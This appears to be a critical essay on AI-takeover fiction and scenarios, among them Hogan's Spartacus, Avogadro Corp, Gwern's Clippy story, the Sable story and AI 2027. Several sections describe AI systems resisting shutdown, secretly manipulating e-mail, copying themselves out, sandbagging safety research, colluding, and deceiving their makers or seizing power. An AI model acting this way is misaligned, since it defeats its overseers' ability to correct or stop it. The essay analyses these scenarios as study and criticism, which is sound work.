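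Ryan's program, P-1, reads newspapers and novels from the computers that typeset them, but Sawyer objects that Ryan never explains how it could understand a single word. He makes a similar complaint about William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), where the growth of intelligence happens offstage. The objection to Ryan was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because language models have since learned to use English mainly from enormous quantities of text. But their makers had to build a training process for the purpose, since access to text isn't enough by itself.

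### An experiment with an off switch

James P. Hogan, a British systems-design engineer, became a full-time writer in 1979, according to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. His novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* came out the same year, and Baen Books reprinted it in the omnibus *Cyber Rogues* (2015). Hogan spends many pages on how a network could stop people from switching it off, a question Brown settles with a bolt of lightning.

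In the twenty-first century, a network called TITAN manages most of the planet's affairs. The blurb of the 1979 Del Rey edition describes technology too complicated for people to handle and a network that is starting to be overwhelmed. TITAN's newest programs can learn, but they have no common sense. When surveyors on the Moon ask for a ridge to be removed, TITAN uses the quickest method it finds, which is to bombard the ridge with rock from a mass driver, a machine built to throw lunar material into space. The surveyors are standing nearby and barely survive. The accident is a clear case of specification failure, and officials keep it from the public.

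Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, proposes to find out what a more advanced network might do by building one on a space station. When Hogan introduces the plan, Dyer's superior, Hoestler, raises two objections. The network might take years to develop a drive to survive, if it ever did, and its failure to develop one wouldn't prove that TITAN couldn't.

To find out what a network could do to protect itself, Dyer builds in the survival instinct and then attacks the network. Assuming the worst about its goals is a sensible way to test a safeguard. But the result can't show how likely TITAN is to develop such an instinct, and a reader who forgets this will mistake the war that follows for a prediction.

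SFBook's short review *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) sets out the novel's premise in three steps: anything intelligent will probably be aware of itself, anything aware of itself will probably want to survive, and anything that wants to survive could easily want to remove people. Dyer's experiment assumes the second step and tests what follows. According to a reader on LibraryThing, the network could menace people without setting out to, as long as it can discover by trial and error that some action helps it get what it is driven to get.

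Governments approve the plan within a week. They use an unfinished station with room for ten thousand people and code-name it Janus, after the Roman god with two faces. Hogan explains that officials would have to tell ordinary colonists the risks, and they don't want the public to know that experts are worried. So they send volunteer soldiers, who can keep a secret. The new network is called Spartacus, after the leader of a slave revolt.

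### How the network repairs itself

Before they leave Earth, an engineer named Fred Hayes invites the team to stop a machine that makes small metal parts. One member pulls out a circuit cartridge. A drone flies out of a rack on the wall, plugs in a replacement and returns to its place.

Frank Wescott, a programmer, thinks the project is a waste of money. He believes a machine can't stop people from cutting its power if the power runs through a hand-operated switch, a point Cahn would make fifteen years later. Wescott tries to outwit the computer and its drones. He removes a cartridge, disconnects the cable that would report the fault, and removes a second cartridge. One drone plugs itself into the silent machine to diagnose it, another finds the loose cable, and a third reconnects the cable. He takes out the main motor, and a drone like a forklift fetches another. He puts an axe through the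 wiring in the wall, and drones lay a new strip. He jams their radio signals, and the computer changes frequency faster than he can follow.

He eventually wins by disabling that computer. Hogan points out that this would not work against a large network, where any of thousands of computers could take over. Self-repair and connection therefore support each other, because drones can replace broken parts only while some computer is left to direct them, and in a network one always is. Leinster's repairman could save civilization by unplugging one box because Joe was the only faulty logic, but Janus has no single box that could be unplugged to stop it.

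The demonstration makes the drones look a little more capable than they are, because a spare motor is already on a nearby shelf. Partridge's vacuum cleaners had no spares at hand. But the spares on Janus need not run out quickly, because the station has automated factories and, as Hogan describes in another chapter, a plant that extracts aluminium, titanium and iron from lunar rock.

### How the conflict escalates

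The only way to teach Spartacus that it is vulnerable is to switch it off and then on again, because it can't learn anything while it is off. Its programming makes it mildly concerned and curious about the interruption, and repeated interruptions should make it look for a way to prevent them. Hogan compares the network to a dog with an itch. On Earth, an ordinary power cut would teach a network the same lesson without anyone intending it.

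The scientists target only the ten main computers that coordinate the rest, because a method that stopped everything and made the station, Janus, uninhabitable would be of no use on Earth. The project's director, Melvin Krantz, expects that without these computers Spartacus will keep working the way a body does when the higher parts of the brain are asleep. Hogan has Krantz explain in a briefing what each side may do next.

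| What people do | What Spartacus may do | What that would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to one main computer | Route power around the break | It wants the computer back and doesn't merely share out its work |
| Open a hand-operated switch on the computer's only power line | Send drones to build a bypass | It has found the cause of the trouble at a place outside itself |
| Tear out the bypass | Build it again, as often as necessary | People can still win, because thousands of them can dismantle faster than drones can repair |
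| Come back to tear it out again | Keep people and their drones away | It has begun to prevent faults as well as repair them |
| Shut down the solar power plant by hand | Lose all its power, unless it has found a way to prevent this | If the shutdown works, people could control a similar network on Earth |
| Fire missiles from ships at the solar receivers | Lose all its power | People have lost the experiment and are trying to save their lives |

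The network becomes dangerous at the fourth step, and Hogan shows how little it needs to understand to get there. Without knowing what a person is, Spartacus can reason that its drones must reach a fault to repair it, and that whatever keeps causing the fault must probably reach it too. It could then lock the door as a form of maintenance. Even Krantz, who thinks it will almost certainly never see people as enemies, accepts that it might get this far.

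The fifth step deals with dependence better than anything in Forster or Leinster. Janus has a separate fusion plant, with its own circuit and some ordinary computers that aren't connected to Spartacus, and these can keep the air and emergency services running while Spartacus is off. Leinster's technician could have shut down the network without hesitating if his society had paid for a similar backup in addition to the system it used.

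Using missiles against the station's power supply counts as cheating, because nobody could do the same to the power supply of the whole Earth. The ships will fire automatically if they lose contact with the station, so Spartacus can't prevent the attack by cutting communications. If the missiles fail, everyone will leave the station, which would also be impossible on Earth.

### How it ends

The people on Janus discover that they can't switch Spartacus off. It learns faster than they expected, and the contest turns into a real war. The Japanese artist Yukinobu Hoshino adapted the story as a comic, which Dark Horse published in English. By *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #11 (of 13)*, Spartacus has cut the communications between the humans and put a barrier around its own systems, and the military is considering nuclear weapons.

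The war ends because Spartacus works out that its attackers are thinking beings that also want to survive, and it stops fighting them. The LibraryThing reader calls the ending optimistic and says Hogan prepares for it earlier through the protective behaviour of Hector, a simulated man through whom Dyer's laboratory program learns about everyday life.

The preparation helps the plot more than the argument. For Spartacus to stop, it has to care about other minds as well as recognize them, and its makers had built in only an instinct to protect itself. A soldier usually knows that his enemy thinks and wants to live, and shoots anyway. Spartacus might still make peace out of self-interest if it saw that people would leave it alone in return. But these people had attacked it for an experiment, so it had little reason to trust them.

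The experiment tested whether people could stop the network, and they could not. Under the rule Krantz announced beforehand, nobody should give TITAN the same powers, however well Spartacus behaved afterwards, because a network that decides to spare people is still out of their control.

The experiment would have been harder to interpret if people had won. Wescott could have said he had been right all along, but the winners would have been armed soldiers who expected trouble, fighting a network that had never fought anyone before. The people of Earth would be unarmed and would not be expecting trouble. The scientists also rely on safety devices they have hidden from Spartacus, and TITAN might know about such devices by the time anyone used them. Krantz himself claims only that a victory would leave people in good shape for some years.

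### Why this is the closest parallel to *Computer One*

Hogan and Collins both start with a civil network that runs power, transport and production and repairs itself. In both novels, the network traces the causes of its faults to the people around it. Collins's network goes from self-repair to self-defence in a single step. Hogan had already divided that step into stages, and at each stage an observer could check whether the network had gone further. His network, Spartacus, can also plan and use anything on the station as a tool, two abilities that Collins's instruction lacked.

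The resemblance doesn't show that Collins had read Hogan, because anyone who thinks long enough about a self-repairing machine will ask how it would respond to someone trying to damage it.

The networks differ in who attacks first. Spartacus responds to people who are trying to disable it, and for much of the conflict its conduct is hard to distinguish from good maintenance. Computer One attacks people who have done nothing to it and are mostly occupied with leisure. Hogan's plot therefore supports the claim that a network might defend itself if attacked, but gives much less support to the claim that a network might attack first. Collins had to rely on competition between species to explain why one would.

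Both stories also make warning the public a problem, though for opposite reasons. Yakuda speaks in public and the network hears him. Hogan's officials tell nobody, because they fear a panic more than they fear TITAN, so the public goes on depending on a system its own managers think might be a lunatic. Secrecy gives them time to test the off switch, but they would need the public's consent to install one on Earth, and their secrecy has kept the public from seeing any need for it.

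## How do stories written since the spread of the web differ?

Hogan had to invent a planetary network before he could write about switching one off. After the web spread, novelists could use a network that their readers already had at home and that carried letters, news, wages and orders to factories. Their machines can manage with less equipment than Computer One, which has to aim the mirrors itself, because a program that can send a convincing e-mail can get people to do things for it. Some later writers also drew on AI risk research and included references so that readers could look up the plot's assumptions.

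### The Three Laws with unlimited power

Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, copyright 1994, just before the web spread. The computer in the novel learns medicine from a hospital's set of fifteen CD-ROMs.

Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds a series of thinking machines that obey Asimov's Three Laws. Because the army wants his software for weapons, he works the Laws so thoroughly into everything the machines learn that removing them would probably leave a machine that could not speak English. A chip company, ChipTec, then offers him processors that exchange signals instantly through a loophole in quantum mechanics, and he uses ten million of them to build Prime Intellect.

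After a gunman shoots at Lawrence in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to take part in any more of his public appearances, even though he orders it to. Lawrence is annoyed but proud, and he has learned that he can't overrule the machine when it thinks somebody is in danger. Two officers who want a machine that will kill are displeased, and ChipTec gives Lawrence about two months to produce something useful before it dismantles the computer.

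Prime Intellect starts looking for a practical application because its existence and Lawrence's job are at stake. Lawrence shows it ChipTec's classified test results, and in less than a minute it works out how to move matter at will. Alarmed, he opens the program that lets him edit its rules. Prime Intellect accepts a rule against altering people without their permission and another against reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a rule against using technology to change people's surroundings without their permission, because the rule conflicts with something it is already doing under the First Law.

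Caroline Hubert, aged 106, is dying of a morphine overdose in a hospital less than two kilometres away. A nurse has been stealing her painkillers, so she lacks the tolerance her chart indicates. Prime Intellect restarts her heart and removes the morphine, then her tumours. It needs more computing power to do anything else for her, so it copies its circuits into some spare silicon. It then reads the medical encyclopaedia and learns that her remaining problem is old age, which will affect everyone else too.

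The plot follows from the words "through inaction" in the First Law. A duty to prevent all harm grows with the ability to prevent it. A robot nurse breaks the Law if it lets one patient fall out of bed. In the mid-1990s roughly 140,000 people died every day, so a machine that could save all of them would break the Law 140,000 times a day by doing nothing. Prime Intellect can therefore take over the world under the Law's original wording, whereas Asimov's Machines had to widen the Law before they could govern.

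Lawrence might have succeeded in adding his last rule an hour earlier, when the machine could not yet help anybody. Once it was keeping Caroline alive, adding the rule counted as a harm. For a few minutes, the circuit breakers in the basement would probably have shut the machine off, but Lawrence can't bring himself to use them because he loves it, and ChipTec's president doesn't want to lose the technology. One of the officers complains that it "makes Colossus look like a pocket calculator". By the time the other telephones for a nuclear strike, Prime Intellect has replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one.

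In the rest of the book nobody can die, and Caroline, who is young again, hates it. Scenes of extreme sexual violence put off many readers. The novel is weak as a scenario because everything depends on a discovery in physics that gives one computer unlimited power in an afternoon. It works better as a thought experiment, since the discovery removes every practical limit on the Laws, so only their wording can stop the machine.

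### Programs that act through people

Nothing in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* requires new physics. Suarez, a software consultant, self-published it in 2006 under his name spelled backwards, and Dutton reissued it in 2009. Matthew Sobol, a rich computer game designer, dies of brain cancer and leaves behind a program that watches news websites for his obituary. When it appears, the program sets off traps that kill two of his programmers. The program then watches for news of other events Sobol expected, and each report triggers the next step. It recruits people through his online games to carry out physical tasks and rewards them with money and rank. It also gets into large companies' computers and threatens to destroy their data if they resist.

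The program is a very long list of instructions of the form "if this happens, do that", and has no mind. Sobol meant the orders he gave it, so this is not a specification failure. People lose control because he was the only one with the authority to change those orders, and he is dead. The police cannot bargain with him or arrest him, as they could with a living blackmailer.

A list of instructions can't cope with events its author didn't foresee, and Sobol would have needed remarkable foresight to anticipate every move by the police. Suarez partly solves this problem with the recruits, who supply the judgement the program lacks. They also answer Cahn's objection that machines cannot cut metal or mould plastic. In *Daemon*, people still do that work, but the program pays them to do it.

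The companies are in much the same position as Leinster's technician. Any company can disconnect its computers, but it would lose its records and the program would keep running elsewhere. Each company therefore has a reason to give in, even if they would all be better off resisting together.

In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), the trouble starts with office politics. David Ryan runs a project at a large internet company called ELOPe, a program that studies people's e-mail and suggests wording that will make the recipient more likely to agree. It uses so many servers that a manager threatens to cut it off. To save the project, Ryan secretly allows the program to change messages by itself and tells it to promote the project's success. ELOPe first gets itself more servers, which it can do because employees request and approve them by e-mail. It soon hires contractors and arranges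 protection for the data centres, and the people who carry out its orders believe that their bosses sent them.

Unlike Computer One's makers, Ryan never tells the program to maintain itself, but ELOPe acquires survival as an instrumental goal because a cancelled project can't succeed. Almost anyone with a budget could make the same specification error. Ryan wanted his project to do well within the company's rules, but he left out the rules because a human assistant would have taken them for granted.

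ELOPe's opponents have a smaller version of Yakuda's problem, since they can't discuss the program by e-mail without revealing their plans to it. But they work in the same building and can talk face to face. They also get help from an auditor who distrusts computers and keeps his records on paper, which the program can't alter. When they try to shut it down, they find that it has copied itself elsewhere. In the end, the few people who know about it leave it running because it seems to be doing good, though they have no better evidence of its motives than Susan Calvin had of the Machines'.

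When Hertling published the novel, its least believable element was a program that could tell which words would persuade a particular manager. Readers who now use language models to write to their own managers will easily believe that. It is harder to believe that so many employees would get replies to messages they had never sent and not tell one another.

### Stories that come with an argument

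The novelists could leave such gaps because they were mainly trying to entertain. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, set himself stricter rules in "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022). According to *Clippy²*, a post on the discussion site Scanalyst, he used only existing ideas about neural networks and the effects of making them bigger, and no software that had yet to be invented. His stated aim was to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning".

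In the story, an earlier accident has led to an international agreement that limits training runs. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook keeps his run just under the limit, because a larger one would need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. His system, HQU, reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy that wants to make paperclips. HQU predicts text well, partly by working out who is speaking and in what situation. Because Clippy's situation is exactly like its own, HQU begins to consider whether it might be Clippy.

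HQU doesn't need to believe this to act on it. Suppose it gives the idea one chance in a billion of being true, and an ordinary day's work is worth 1 to it. If a successful Clippy would gain 10^15, acting like Clippy has an expected value of 10^15 ÷ 10^9, which is a million times the value of the day's work.

The same arithmetic would justify acting out any story with a large enough reward. If HQU had read about a machine that received a reward of 10^15 for staying in its box, it would have had just as good a reason to stay there. A machine whose conduct depends on which web page it read last could still be dangerous enough for the plot, but then the takeover doesn't follow naturally from HQU's reasoning.

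The story takes less than half an hour to read, but following all its links would take weeks. The page hides the links until the reader points at a word, so a newcomer may assume the jargon is invented and then find that it has a source. The links let a reader check that a technique exists, but not that a machine would want to use it, and the plot depends most on what HQU wants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods. A company runs a new AI called Sable overnight on difficult mathematics. Sable realizes that it wants things its makers don't want, hides this, and gets copies of itself outside the company. It isn't yet capable enough to win openly, so it quietly collects money and helpers. It then causes an epidemic, and people give AI more and more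 resources in the hope of a cure, until Sable no longer needs people and they die.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that things will end this way, not that they will happen this way. Similarly, you can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, objected in a review that their case relies on a sudden leap in ability that they do not defend. Max Harms, a colleague of theirs, replied that the case doesn't need one.

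The chess comparison protects the story from criticism of its details, but it also means the story can't serve as evidence. If any series of events could lead to the same ending, a reader can't tell from the next few years whether its prediction is right. We trust the prediction about chess because many people have played chess programs and lost.

### A scenario with dates and numbers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and gives specific details. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 and later worked at OpenAI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that someone who missed the date on the earlier scenario could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it livelier. The *About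 Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo runs, says that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours".

The story starts in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often bungle the job. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, which do a year's worth of research every week.

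Agent-4's training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for looking honest, whether or not it was, so it cares about success and treats the rules as a nuisance, much as a businessman might treat regulations. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, since this happens all the time in research, but the copies as a group try to survive and gain influence. It is much easier to believe that copies with one owner and the same training would act together, so Partridge's objection to Collins is weaker here.

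An older model notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when somebody adds random noise to it, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Staff write a worried memo, and somebody leaks it to the New York Times. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In this branch, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than the company. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other branch, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control.

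Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the AI waits more than two years after it has effectively won to be certain that it can run the physical economy without people. This answers Cahn's point about factories well. But Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 per cent, since keeping them alive would take very few of its resources. Lifland and his co-authors also tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not find a realistic one.

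### What the notes let a reader check

Every chapter of *AI 2027* has a date, and many of its claims have numbers in the margin. In the main text, coding assistants in mid-2025 "function more like employees", which is too vague to test. A note adds a testable prediction that they will score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing faults in software. Collins's essay gives a few dates, but his novel contains no figure that a reader could have checked in 1995 to see whether the world was on course for Computer One.

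AI 2027 also uses its notes to mark places where the story could have gone differently, which a novelist could not do in the middle of a chapter without spoiling it. When OpenBrain catches Agent-4 sabotaging research, AI 2027 adds in a note that it is "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught".

Separate papers cover computing power, timing, the speed of the later stages, the AI's goals and security. Alexander complains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed these papers, which he thinks turn a "cool story" into a researched contribution to the debate. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. It also named April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. The model is stolen before then, but Agent-4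 and both endings come later.

The supporting papers relate to the story in different ways. Lifland told AXRP that the figures for computing power came early and went almost directly into the text. For the AI's goals, the authors listed several possibilities and used the one they thought likeliest, though he recalls giving it a probability of only about 10 or 20 per cent. The work on timing came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so it mostly explains a date the authors had already chosen. That date came from Kokotajlo's view that AI was already good at most things except long tasks. A mistake in the timing paper therefore wouldn't refute the original reason for choosing 2027.

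By the time the scenario came out, 2027 was also earlier than its authors' middle estimates. Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, and Lifland thought there was an even chance of a superhuman programmer by 2030. They kept 2027 because they considered it close to the most likely year, which can be earlier than the even-odds date. For example, a parcel may be more likely to arrive tomorrow than on any other day, but because some parcels take weeks, it may have only an even chance of arriving by next Thursday.

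The story also does not follow the most likely event at every point. Lifland gives the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would leave out every such event. But the chance that none occurs over three years is 0.97^36, or about one in three, so a story without any would probably be wrong. Lifland thinks the story should have included more strange events, though critics could have pointed to each one as improbable.

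### The argument about the curve

The best-known criticism came in June 2025 from a blogger called titotal, who examined the timing model. Part of it extends a trend in the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time for all future doublings, however many there are, is

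6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

On this curve, AI would be able to complete tasks of any length after five years. With a reduction of 5 per cent instead of 10, this would take ten years. Much of the result therefore depends on a percentage that nobody can measure very well and on the curve's shape, and titotal argued that the evidence for this shape was thin.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and he and his co-authors changed the model, but he did not accept titotal's wider view that exercises of this kind have little value. Lifland also credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that people disagree strongly about how far the curve bends, and that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions. It now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. The notes let an outsider find the weak assumption,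 and the forecasters had to respond to him. Nobody could check Collins's forecast in this way, because it came without a calculation.

Lifland had hoped more people would respond with rival scenarios. A few did, but their scenarios disappointed him, and many readers argued only about the year in the title.

### Scoring the story against events

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they compared the pace of real progress with the story's. They estimated that progress overall was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on course.

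| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Assistants that use a computer for you | On sale, but not widely used | Much the same |

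They could then redate the later chapters. The story begins in April 2025 and reaches the start of 2027 after 21 months. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months take about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), ending in December 2027. The year in which AI goes from automating programming to outclassing people at everything would therefore run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

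The 65 per cent figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected, so counting each prediction equally gives an average pace of 75 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, so that computing power would not dominate, and got the less flattering 65 per cent.

One of the misses was about the past, because the story assumed that AI was already speeding up research at the start of 2025. METR, the organization that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, then ran a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. The authors lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the start. In one reply, the AI Futures Project admitted, "We really wish we had better estimates".

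Some of the successes were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that their description of how companies train AI was already true when they published it. Other predictions are hard to score because their wording is loose. One reader pointed out that the story has companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often. Another prediction was that AI systems would stop producing outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Lifland and Kokotajlo weren't sure whether to count the episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", since users had partly provoked it.

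Later in 2026, the authors regraded the scenario and estimated that real events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. Events had not necessarily sped up since the last grading, because the authors had also removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that AI had failed to reach. Their largest error was in predicting how important an issue the public would consider AI. They suspect that they chose a bad survey question, which may be true, but forecasters seldom look for such flaws in questions they got right.

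They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", was "more of a miss". In the story, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and they had seen no sign of this. OpenBrain is also reasonably secure against criminals and disloyal staff by then, but they doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic deserved the same rating, because neither was yet secure against AI agents.

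All these grades concern how fast AI is improving and how companies and governments respond, not whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, as reposted on the forum LessWrong, observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 after the committee's vote and the warning signs disappear, as they also would have if the retraining had worked.

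## What can a plot show, and where does it mislead?

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because it contains dates and figures. Most novels about runaway machines contain very few, so readers deciding whether to take one seriously have to judge its plot. A good plot can make an argument clearer and easier to test, but it can also make a weak argument more convincing, often by the same means.

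### What a plot does for an argument

A novelist has to decide what would happen on the first day something goes wrong, while an essayist can write that dependence on a network is dangerous without deciding this. In "A Logic Named Joe", Leinster needed somebody to ask for a shutdown, somebody with the authority to refuse, and a reason for refusing. Working this out put in causal order three problems that might look separate in a list: crime, dependence and an unused off switch. People in the story already depend on the network when the crime starts, and that is why the technician leaves it running.

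In *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, the philosophers De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) compare speculative fiction with the everyday habit of imagining how things could have been different. A woman who rents a flat may wonder what would have happened if she had bought a house five years ago. She changes one link in a chain of causes and works out the rest. Most people change very little, and hardly anybody wonders what would happen if planes fell upwards. Novelists change more and follow the results further. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974), soldiers travel so fast that they are away for months while centuries pass on Earth. A physicist could calculate the difference between the clocks, but Haldeman also works out how food prices, sexual customs and the language have changed by the time the soldiers get home.

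A plot can have consequences that surprise even a reader who accepted its assumptions. In Roger Williams's novel, a machine with unlimited power takes over the world in order to obey Asimov's First Law, which sounds like a protection for people. One coherent plot like this, however unlikely, refutes the claim that a machine bound by the Law could never take over, because that claim allows no exceptions. Williams's physics is probably impossible, but that doesn't matter here because the claim is about the wording of the Law. It would matter if the claim were that a locked-in machine could not escape, and the machine in the plot escaped through a loophole in quantum mechanics.

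Characters can also raise objections that readers are likely to have. Hogan's programmer Wescott thinks people could always cut the power by hand, and Hogan lets him take an axe to a machine to prove it. This was fair of Hogan, since Cahn later made much the same objection in earnest. But an author writes both sides of every debate and decides who wins. A reader can ask whether a real sceptic would accept the character as a spokesman, and whether the author answered the character's argument or only killed him off.

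A plot is perhaps most useful for showing how sensible people ignore a warning. The reader can see a danger that the character can't, which critics call dramatic irony. *Stable Strategies for Personal Development* (Stoner, 2020) discusses a short story by Eileen Gunn in which an office worker named Margaret seeks radical genetic enhancements to get a job in middle management. Readers can see the flaw in her plan, but she can't. Forster uses the same device when Vashti complains about the music and a committee reassures her. Most readers have accepted similar reassurance themselves, and it is uncomfortable to watch someone else accept it when you know how the story ends.

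### Lectures, and experts whom nobody believes

Collins, Hogan and Asimov all stop the action for a talk. Yakuda addresses a symposium, Krantz gives a briefing, and Calvin explains the Machines to Byerley. A lecture lets the author state the premises plainly and in order, so readers can disagree with a specific one. If Collins had shown only the mirrors turning, few readers would have realized that Yakuda's theory rests on Lorenz's account of fighting between animals.

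The drawback is that nothing happens while a character lectures, and the other characters can only listen. But critics tolerate some lectures better than others. Kirkus Reviews disliked the pontificating in *Computer One*, yet its 1990 review of Michael Crichton's *Jurassic Park* was more forgiving. It described the mathematician Ian Malcolm as Crichton's mouthpiece "in long diatribes", and found the moralizing intrusive but said it rarely slowed the story. One likely reason is that the dinosaurs escape and start eating people, so the reader sees Malcolm's argument come true, whereas Yakuda in *Computer One* has to make his case before anyone has attacked him.

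The dinosaurs don't make Malcolm's argument any better, of course. His prediction comes true because Crichton decided that the park would fail.

The disbelieved expert has a similar advantage and a similar flaw. Through Sledge and Yakuda, a reader learns that a warning can be correct, reach the right people, and still achieve nothing. Sledge is a penniless lodger with a stock of impossible stories, and Yakuda presents a theory of human extinction to people who have come to a symposium to discuss leisure. But the reader, unlike their listeners, already knows from the blurb that the machine is dangerous. Somebody at the symposium would have heard only a biologist near retirement with an alarming theory and one odd measurement, and could reasonably have ignored the warning.

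Novelists also choose which experts to write about. Suppose that officials ignore 100 experts who each predict a disaster, and 5 of the experts are right. A thriller about one of the other 95 would end with nothing happening, so novelists write about the 5. Their readers meet only ignored experts who turn out to be right, and may conclude that ignored experts usually are, although 95 of the 100 in this example are wrong. Ignoring all 100 could still be foolish if the five disasters were bad enough and precautions were cheap, but that argument doesn't depend on ignored experts usually being right.

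### Can readers gain knowledge from fiction?

The philosopher Gregory Currie has long been interested in how anyone could learn from a novel. He pointed out in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* that most fiction is false and that readers generally know it.

De Smedt and De Cruz answer that people learn from thought experiments, which are also invented. They compare a 2003 paper by Bostrom with Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964). In the novel, scientists who have built a simulated world discover that they live in one themselves. Bostrom used probability theory to argue that, if future generations run such simulations, we are probably living in one. Only Galouye asks what the builders owe the people inside, and whether those people have souls.

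De Smedt and De Cruz go further and argue that fiction can be better than a philosopher's thought experiment because readers become absorbed in a story, which psychologists call transportation. In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five workers unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people say they would divert it, and few are upset about the one who dies. De Smedt and De Cruz contrast this with an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which enemies find a fleet of refugees every 33 minutes and the leaders suspect that one of the fleet's ships is giving it away. They destroy the ship, which had 1,345 passengers, and 47,973 people survive. By numbers alone, this decision is easier than the trolley problem, since about 36 people live for each one who dies, instead of five. But the characters agonize over it, and the president keeps a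 piece of paper with the ship's name on her desk.

How terrible the decision in the episode seems to viewers also depends partly on what the television network thought they would put up with, a problem De Smedt and De Cruz mention only in a footnote. In the original script, the pilots could see people through the ship's windows. The network objected, and the broadcast version leaves it unclear whether anyone was still on board.

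The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers several versions of the trolley problem and found that their judgments depended on which version they read first. De Smedt and De Cruz conclude that context matters to moral thinking, so philosophers should add more of it. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* concludes that fiction can be expected to bias readers even more than a short thought experiment does, because it contains the variables that a good experiment has to exclude.

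Which of them is right depends on whether the detail bears on the question. If you want to know whether a frightened committee would use an off switch, the fear is part of what you are studying, and a three-sentence version leaves it out. But a moving death scene can't help you work out whether a self-repairing program would come to treat people as faults, and it may well distract you. Schwitzgebel, who also writes science fiction, took a similar view when De Cruz interviewed him. He thought emotion was especially valuable in moral questions but said people sometimes need to set it aside.

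In *Book Symposium*, an online discussion of his book *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Currie writes that the comparison between fictions and thought experiments "breaks down under pressure". Lamarque, in a review also titled *Imagining and Knowing*, explains that Currie's main reasons are the complexity of literary stories and the importance of their style. A good novel loses something when it is paraphrased, unlike the trolley problem. Currie also suggests that readers may only be pretending to learn, much as they pretend that the characters exist. But he accepts that people can learn facts about history or geography from an author they have reason to trust.

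A novelist can tell us what a character is thinking, which gives us a certainty about other minds that we never have in ordinary life. Currie fears that this makes readers overconfident about understanding real people, and his worry applies especially well to stories about AI. Readers of *AI 2027* know what Agent-4 wants, whereas the staff of OpenBrain have only its behaviour and some odd test results. Researchers who study real models are in the same position as the staff, as Biyani and colleagues were when models refused to stop.

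Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that Currie underrates the part that imagination plays in science. He argues that science aims at bold discoveries, which often overturn what people thought they knew and may later be overturned themselves. This is true, but scientists also have ways of finding out that a bold idea is wrong. If Collins had submitted his comparison with the dinosaurs to a journal of palaeontology, a referee would have pointed out the role of the asteroid. Schellekens sums up Currie's achievement more fairly in *Book Symposium*, saying that he has no decisive case against learning from fiction but has shown that its defenders need better evidence.

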